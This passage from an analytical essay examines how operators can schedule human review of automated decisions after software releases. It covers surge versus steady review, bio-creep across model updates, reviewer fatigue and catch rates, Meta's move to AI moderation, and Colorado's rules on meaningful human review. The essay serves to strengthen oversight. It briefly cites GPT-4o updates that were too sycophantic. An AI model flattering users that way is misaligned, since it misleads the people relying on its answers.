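Reviewers get tired, and if a fourfold increase in cases makes them less careful, some of the extra checks are worthless. The testers in Anthropic's permission study seem to have become less careful as they saw more prompts. An operator can add reviewers instead of lengthening shifts, but borrowed staff may know less about the cases. The evidence on fatigue is mixed, since a lighter workload hardly reduced the rubber-stamping of risky code at Vercel.

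When people review decisions before they take effect, sending them more cases than they can handle delays those decisions. Suppose a team can review 100 cases a day, and the operator sends it 400 a day for the five days after a release, then 40 a day. By the end of the fifth day, 1,500 cases are waiting, and the last person in the queue will wait 15 days. The team then reduces the backlog by 60 cases a day, so clearing it takes another 25 days. If there is a release every 30 days, the queue empties just as the next release arrives. The team has still reviewed only 100 cases a day, so it hasn't found problems any sooner. Reviewing decisions after they take effect spares people the wait, but the team still needs more reviewers to review more cases a day.

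Another objection is that some faults appear only after the extra review has ended. A benefits system that mishandles students may look sound until they apply in September, and Vercel's example of a cache that never expires would take time to fill a database. A longer review period helps only if the operator can guess how long a fault will take to appear. A predictable review period may also fail to show how a system behaves when people are watching it less closely.

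Increasing review after every release also encourages teams to bundle changes. Going from 40 reviews a day to 400 for five days adds 1,800 reviews, so ten changes require 18,000 extra reviews if released separately and 1,800 if released together. If each change has a 5% chance of being faulty, the bundle has about a 40% chance of containing at least one fault. The team then has to work out which change caused it, and a rollback removes the good changes too. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o showed how hard it can be to diagnose a combination of changes. An operator can reduce the incentive to bundle by basing the amount of review on what changed.

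With 50 releases a week, a pace that Cloudflare has exceeded for one of its systems, about 36 five-day windows would be open at any moment. The operator would have to review 400 cases a day permanently, or 12,000 every 30 days. If it could review only 3,000 in that time, it would be back to 100 a day, with no increase at all.

### The same reviews on a different schedule

A simple model separates the benefit of timing reviews well from the benefit of doing more of them. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and its operator releases a new version every 30 days and can do 3,000 reviews between releases. A fault makes 0.1% of decisions wrong, or 10 a day. Reviewers recognise every error they see, and the operator repairs the fault as soon as reviewers find an error.

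If the operator spreads the reviews evenly, people check 100 decisions a day and find an average of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 wrong ones. They therefore take an average of 10 days to find the first one, no matter when the fault began. By then the fault has caused about 100 wrong decisions.

Alternatively, people could check 400 decisions a day for the first five days and 40 a day for the other 25, which also adds up to 3,000. They would find 0.4 wrong decisions a day during the surge and 0.04 a day afterwards. For a fault that begins at deployment, the average wait is:

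average wait = [(1 − e^−2) / 0.4 + e^−2 × (1 − e^−1) / 0.04] ÷ (1 − e^−3) ≈ 4.5 days

The first term in the brackets is the average time the fault lasts during the surge. The second is the average time it lasts in the quiet period, multiplied by the 14% chance that it survives the surge. Dividing by 1 − e^−3 accounts for the 5% of faults that last through the whole cycle and into the next surge.

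A fault that begins at a random moment in the 25 quiet days takes 12.1 days to find, because people check only 40 decisions a day until the next release. Let s be the share of faults that begin at deployment. The surge and the even schedule are equally good when:

4.53s + 12.06(1 − s) = 10

This gives s ≈ 27%, so the surge finds faults sooner on average if more than about 27% of them begin at deployment. The table also includes a milder surge and one that leaves no reviews for the rest of the cycle.

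| Reviews a day, first 5 days | Reviews a day, other 25 days | Wait if the fault begins at deployment | Wait if it begins later | Share at deployment needed to beat even review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 days | 10 days | Not applicable |
| 200 | 80 | 7.5 days | 10.3 days | 12% |
| 400 | 40 | 4.5 days | 12.1 days | 27% |
| 600 | 0 | 3.0 days | 15.5 days | 44% |

The milder surge is a good choice for an operator who doesn't know when faults begin, because it loses little if most of them begin late. If half of all faults begin at deployment, the surge of 400 has the shortest average wait of the four, at 8.3 days. If Google's "most" also applied to wrong decisions, the operator would be well above the 27% threshold.

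The threshold depends on the size of the fault, however. Under even review, a fault that makes 1% of decisions wrong takes one day to find. With the surge of 400, it takes a quarter of a day if it begins at deployment and 2.3 days if it begins later, so the surge shortens the average time only if more than about 63% of such faults begin at deployment. Size matters because small faults that begin late often last until the next surge, when reviewers find them quickly. Reviewers usually find larger late faults before then, while review is thin, and would have found them sooner under the even schedule.

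The result also depends on reviewers staying as careful as before. If they recognise only half of the errors during the surge and all of them afterwards, a fault that begins at deployment takes 10.4 days to find instead of 4.5. The surge then brings no gain, even if every fault begins at deployment. An operator who plans to quadruple the number of reviews therefore needs to know whether reviewers still catch the same share of errors, which can't be determined from the number of reviews completed.

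### Updates that each pass while quality falls

Reviewing every release can also miss a decline that builds up over several releases. Medical researchers call a similar problem in drug trials "bio-creep". It arises when a new drug only has to be not much worse than an existing one, and then becomes the standard for judging the next one.

Medical software has the same problem once its makers can update it. In 2019 the American regulator, the FDA, proposed a framework for changes to medical software that uses machine learning. A manufacturer would describe in advance what kinds of change it planned and how it would keep the device safe and effective after them. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined automatic rules for approving such changes and measured how often each rule approved bad updates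 and good ones. Some were simple rules that a regulator might consider but that carried no guarantee about errors. Others controlled errors over the whole series of updates, for example by limiting the expected number of bad approvals. In their simulations, bio-creep, a gradual decline in accuracy over repeated updates, frequently occurred under the simple rules.

Suppose a hospital's program is right in 95% of cases, and a rule approves any update that is no more than 0.5 percentage points worse than the version it replaces. If each update is 0.4 points worse, the rule approves every one.

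| Version | Accuracy | Against the previous version | Against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% | | |
| Update 1 | 94.6% | 0.4 points worse, passes | 0.4 points worse, passes |
| Update 2 | 94.2% | 0.4 points worse, passes | 0.8 points worse, fails |
| Update 10 | 91.0% | 0.4 points worse, passes | 4.0 points worse, fails |

Ten updates have each passed a comparison with the previous version, yet the error rate has risen from 5% to 9%. Comparing each version with the original instead would have stopped the rise at the second update.

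Luck can have the same effect even if the rule has no tolerance. If a test wrongly passes 5% of harmful updates and a manufacturer submits 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. That update then becomes the standard for the next comparison, so an even worse one can pass.

The decline is also much easier to detect when the latest version is compared with a fixed older one, because the gap between them keeps growing while the difference between neighbouring versions stays small. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, reviewers would have to judge about 48,000 cases from each version to tell an error rate of 5.4% from one of 5%, but only about 640 from each to tell 9% from 5%.

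Temporarily increasing human review doesn't prevent bio-creep, the gradual decline in performance over successive updates, if reviewers compare each release only with the one before it. For example, OpenAI's March and April updates were both too sycophantic, so comparing the April update only with the March one would have understated how far the model had moved from earlier versions.

A fixed standard can also mislead, because the cases may change. Beating a five-year-old program means little if neither program suits today's patients. The stronger approval rules have a similar limit. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that such procedures control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. The operator therefore needs to compare the new version both with the old one, running in shadow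 on current cases, and with a minimum standard that doesn't depend on any version.

### Other ways to use the reviewers

An operator could increase review only for risky changes. This avoids most of the work of reviewing harmless releases and gives teams less reason to bundle them. If a fifth of Vercel's pull requests are labelled HIGH, its figures imply that they account for about four-fifths of all reverts, so a label assigned in advance can identify most of the changes that are later reverted. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 law, defines a "material update" in terms that an operator could borrow. The definition covers a new version, setting or patch that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance. Routine maintenance and bug fixes don't count if they have no such effect.

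Somebody has to judge the risk before the release, but a change like Cloudflare's to its database permissions can look harmless. A sensible policy would treat a change as risky when nobody can say what it affects.

Ending the increase in review when results meet a set standard, rather than on a fixed date, suits operators who don't know how long a fault will take to appear. But the exit rule is only as reliable as the reviewers. Under Dodge's factory plan, with 5% of items defective and 100 good items in a row required to end full inspection, a perfect inspector checks 3,358 items on average before reaching that point. An inspector who catches 13.6% of defects, the rate in Anthropic's study, would see an apparent defect rate of 0.68% and end full inspection after about 144 items on average. That catch rate comes from coding prompts and may not apply elsewhere.

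Those 144 items contain about seven defects, of which the inspector notices one. Sampling then continues for about 2,900 items before the inspector notices another. Overall, people check about 9% of items instead of 90%, and 4.9% of the items leaving the factory are defective, almost the same as with no inspection. Ending full inspection on a set date would at least have kept people checking for the planned period, though they would still have missed most of the defects in the items they checked.

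A permanent minimum of random review protects against the faults that a temporary increase misses. In the model, moving the last 40 reviews a day into the surge shortens the time to find a fault that begins at deployment only from 4.5 days to 3.0. But a fault that begins later then takes 15.5 days to find instead of 12.1, since nobody can find it before the next release. A random minimum also covers unannounced changes and unforeseen kinds of fault. However, a small minimum finds faults slowly. At 40 reviews a day with no surge, a fault affecting 0.1% of decisions takes 25 days to find.

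All three alternatives depend on the catch rate, which an operator can measure by inserting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers recognise. The vendor in Anthropic's study did this with its dangerous commands. The result can correct the count of real errors:

estimated errors among the reviewed cases = errors found ÷ catch rate

If reviewers find three real errors in 2,000 cases and recognise 30% of the test errors, the 2,000 cases probably contained about ten real errors. The operator can also use test errors to check whether a surge in review is tiring the reviewers. About 40 test errors before the surge and 40 during it give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 30%.

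Test errors can make reviewers seem better at catching real errors than they are. With a fault that affects 0.1% of decisions, 2,000 reviews contain about two real errors, so 40 test errors would outnumber them twenty to one. People may look harder when they meet errors often, which might partly explain why they caught far more in Yan's study, where overreach was common, than in Anthropic's. An operator would therefore do better to insert test errors rarely and over a long period. The test errors also have to resemble real ones, which is difficult for a kind of fault that nobody has yet seen, and somebody has to make sure that the test errors never take effect.

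### Meta's moderators

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is replacing much of its human review of users' posts with language models. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, the models have taken over roughly half of the moderation requests that people used to handle. Meta plans to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The change is expected to save it billions a year.

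Meta disputes that cost is the reason. It says that in tests since March, its models have made 13% fewer errors than people when enforcing its policies and caught 10% more violations. One insider objects that the models still remove harmless posts or quietly hide them from other users, and that there isn't enough oversight for such a rapid rollout.

Both claims can be true. If people are wrong in 5% of cases, a model that makes 13% fewer errors is wrong in 4.35%. Over a million decisions, that means 43,500 mistakes instead of 50,000, which is a real improvement but still leaves many harmless posts for the insider to find. The models may also make different kinds of mistakes. A tired moderator makes scattered errors, while a model that misreads one sort of joke may remove every example of it. An average error rate doesn't show this difference. The Decoder also doesn't report how Meta decided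 which answers in its tests were correct.

Meta is also changing the model during the rollout. It had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. Tests of one model are weak evidence about the other, so the comparison with human reviewers needs repeating after the switch. A temporary increase in review makes sense here because the switch affects every decision at once and Meta has chosen its date.

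But the rollout is reducing Meta's capacity for such an increase, because it has already led to layoffs, especially among outside contractors. A company can quadruple its reviews for five days only if it still has enough trained moderators, since rehiring them would take longer than that. The models are also trained on past decisions by human reviewers. As people decide fewer cases, Meta will have fewer recent examples of how to judge new slang or kinds of abuse, unless it keeps paying people to review a random sample.

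### Colorado's test of real review

Colorado's Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers decisions about jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and public benefits, but not content moderation. Its definition of "meaningful human review" is unusually concrete. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and training in how to review it. They must also consider the relevant primary evidence available, understand what the system's output is for and what produced it, and not "default to the system output".

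The state's Department of Law adopted rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the parts that matter most to employers. If a system ranks or scores a job applicant and the employer looks at the result before deciding, Rule 6.2 presumes that the result materially influenced the decision. The Act's duties then apply unless the employer rebuts the presumption with evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed other substantial information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so.

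Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who sees candidates' scores but also studies work samples and interviews every candidate. That manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the review, but one who hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else can't. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's rules leave out systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review, while Colorado's Act has no such blanket exclusion.

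A temporary increase in human review can leave reviewers without enough time for each case. If a reviewer normally spends five minutes on each case and an operator quadruples the caseload without adding staff, the reviewer has 75 seconds for each. The operator could report more reviews, but would have weaker evidence that any of them was independent.

The list of evidence includes a decision by the employer that was "not consistent with the ADMT output" (ADMT is the Act's abbreviation for automated decision-making technology). Such a decision is some evidence that reviewers don't simply accept the system's answers. But, like the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, this evidence depends on the system's quality as well as the reviewers' care, and a company could create it by overruling a few scores at random. Test errors would be better evidence because they show whether reviewers disagree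 when they should.

Colorado also gives people a right to review after a decision goes against them. According to Staney, the company has 30 days to send a notice explaining the system's role. If the person then asks for a human review, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without AI assistance.

This protects individuals better than it detects faults. A company that used all the time allowed could take 75 days after the person asked to correct its first wrong decision. In the model, a fault that lasted 75 days would cause 750 wrong decisions, compared with about 100 under even random review. People also have no reason to appeal errors in their favour, so the requests would not reveal wrong approvals.

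The Act also limits this right by requiring review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The rules let a company weigh the possible harm to the person against the cost and feasibility of review and the availability of qualified staff, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A company that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence. A faulty release could lead to many requests at once, and the company could then refuse some of them because it has too few reviewers, just when the results would be most informative.

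The Act makes it easier to connect errors with releases. Developers must notify the companies that use their systems about material updates within a reasonable time. People who receive an adverse decision can ask for the system's version number, and companies may need to keep version identifiers and change logs for three years. A company could therefore track how often its reviewers overturn each version's decisions, and treat a jump after an update as a warning sign. The Act's provisions on companies' records, notices and reviews don't require this tracking or more review after a material update.

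Businesses and consumer groups disagree about how strict the rules should be. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce about the October draft, Crenshaw (2026) called several requirements unworkable in practice and complained that the department had published no cost estimate. He asked for at least twelve months to comply, a grace period or, failing those, staged dates that put the most important duties, such as meaningful human review, first. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two consumer groups jointly urged stronger rules.

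It may be some time before anyone learns how Colorado will judge a company's evidence, because xAI, an AI company, is challenging the Act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the Act. The state's attorney general, who alone can enforce the Act, cannot do so until 14 days after the court rules on that request.
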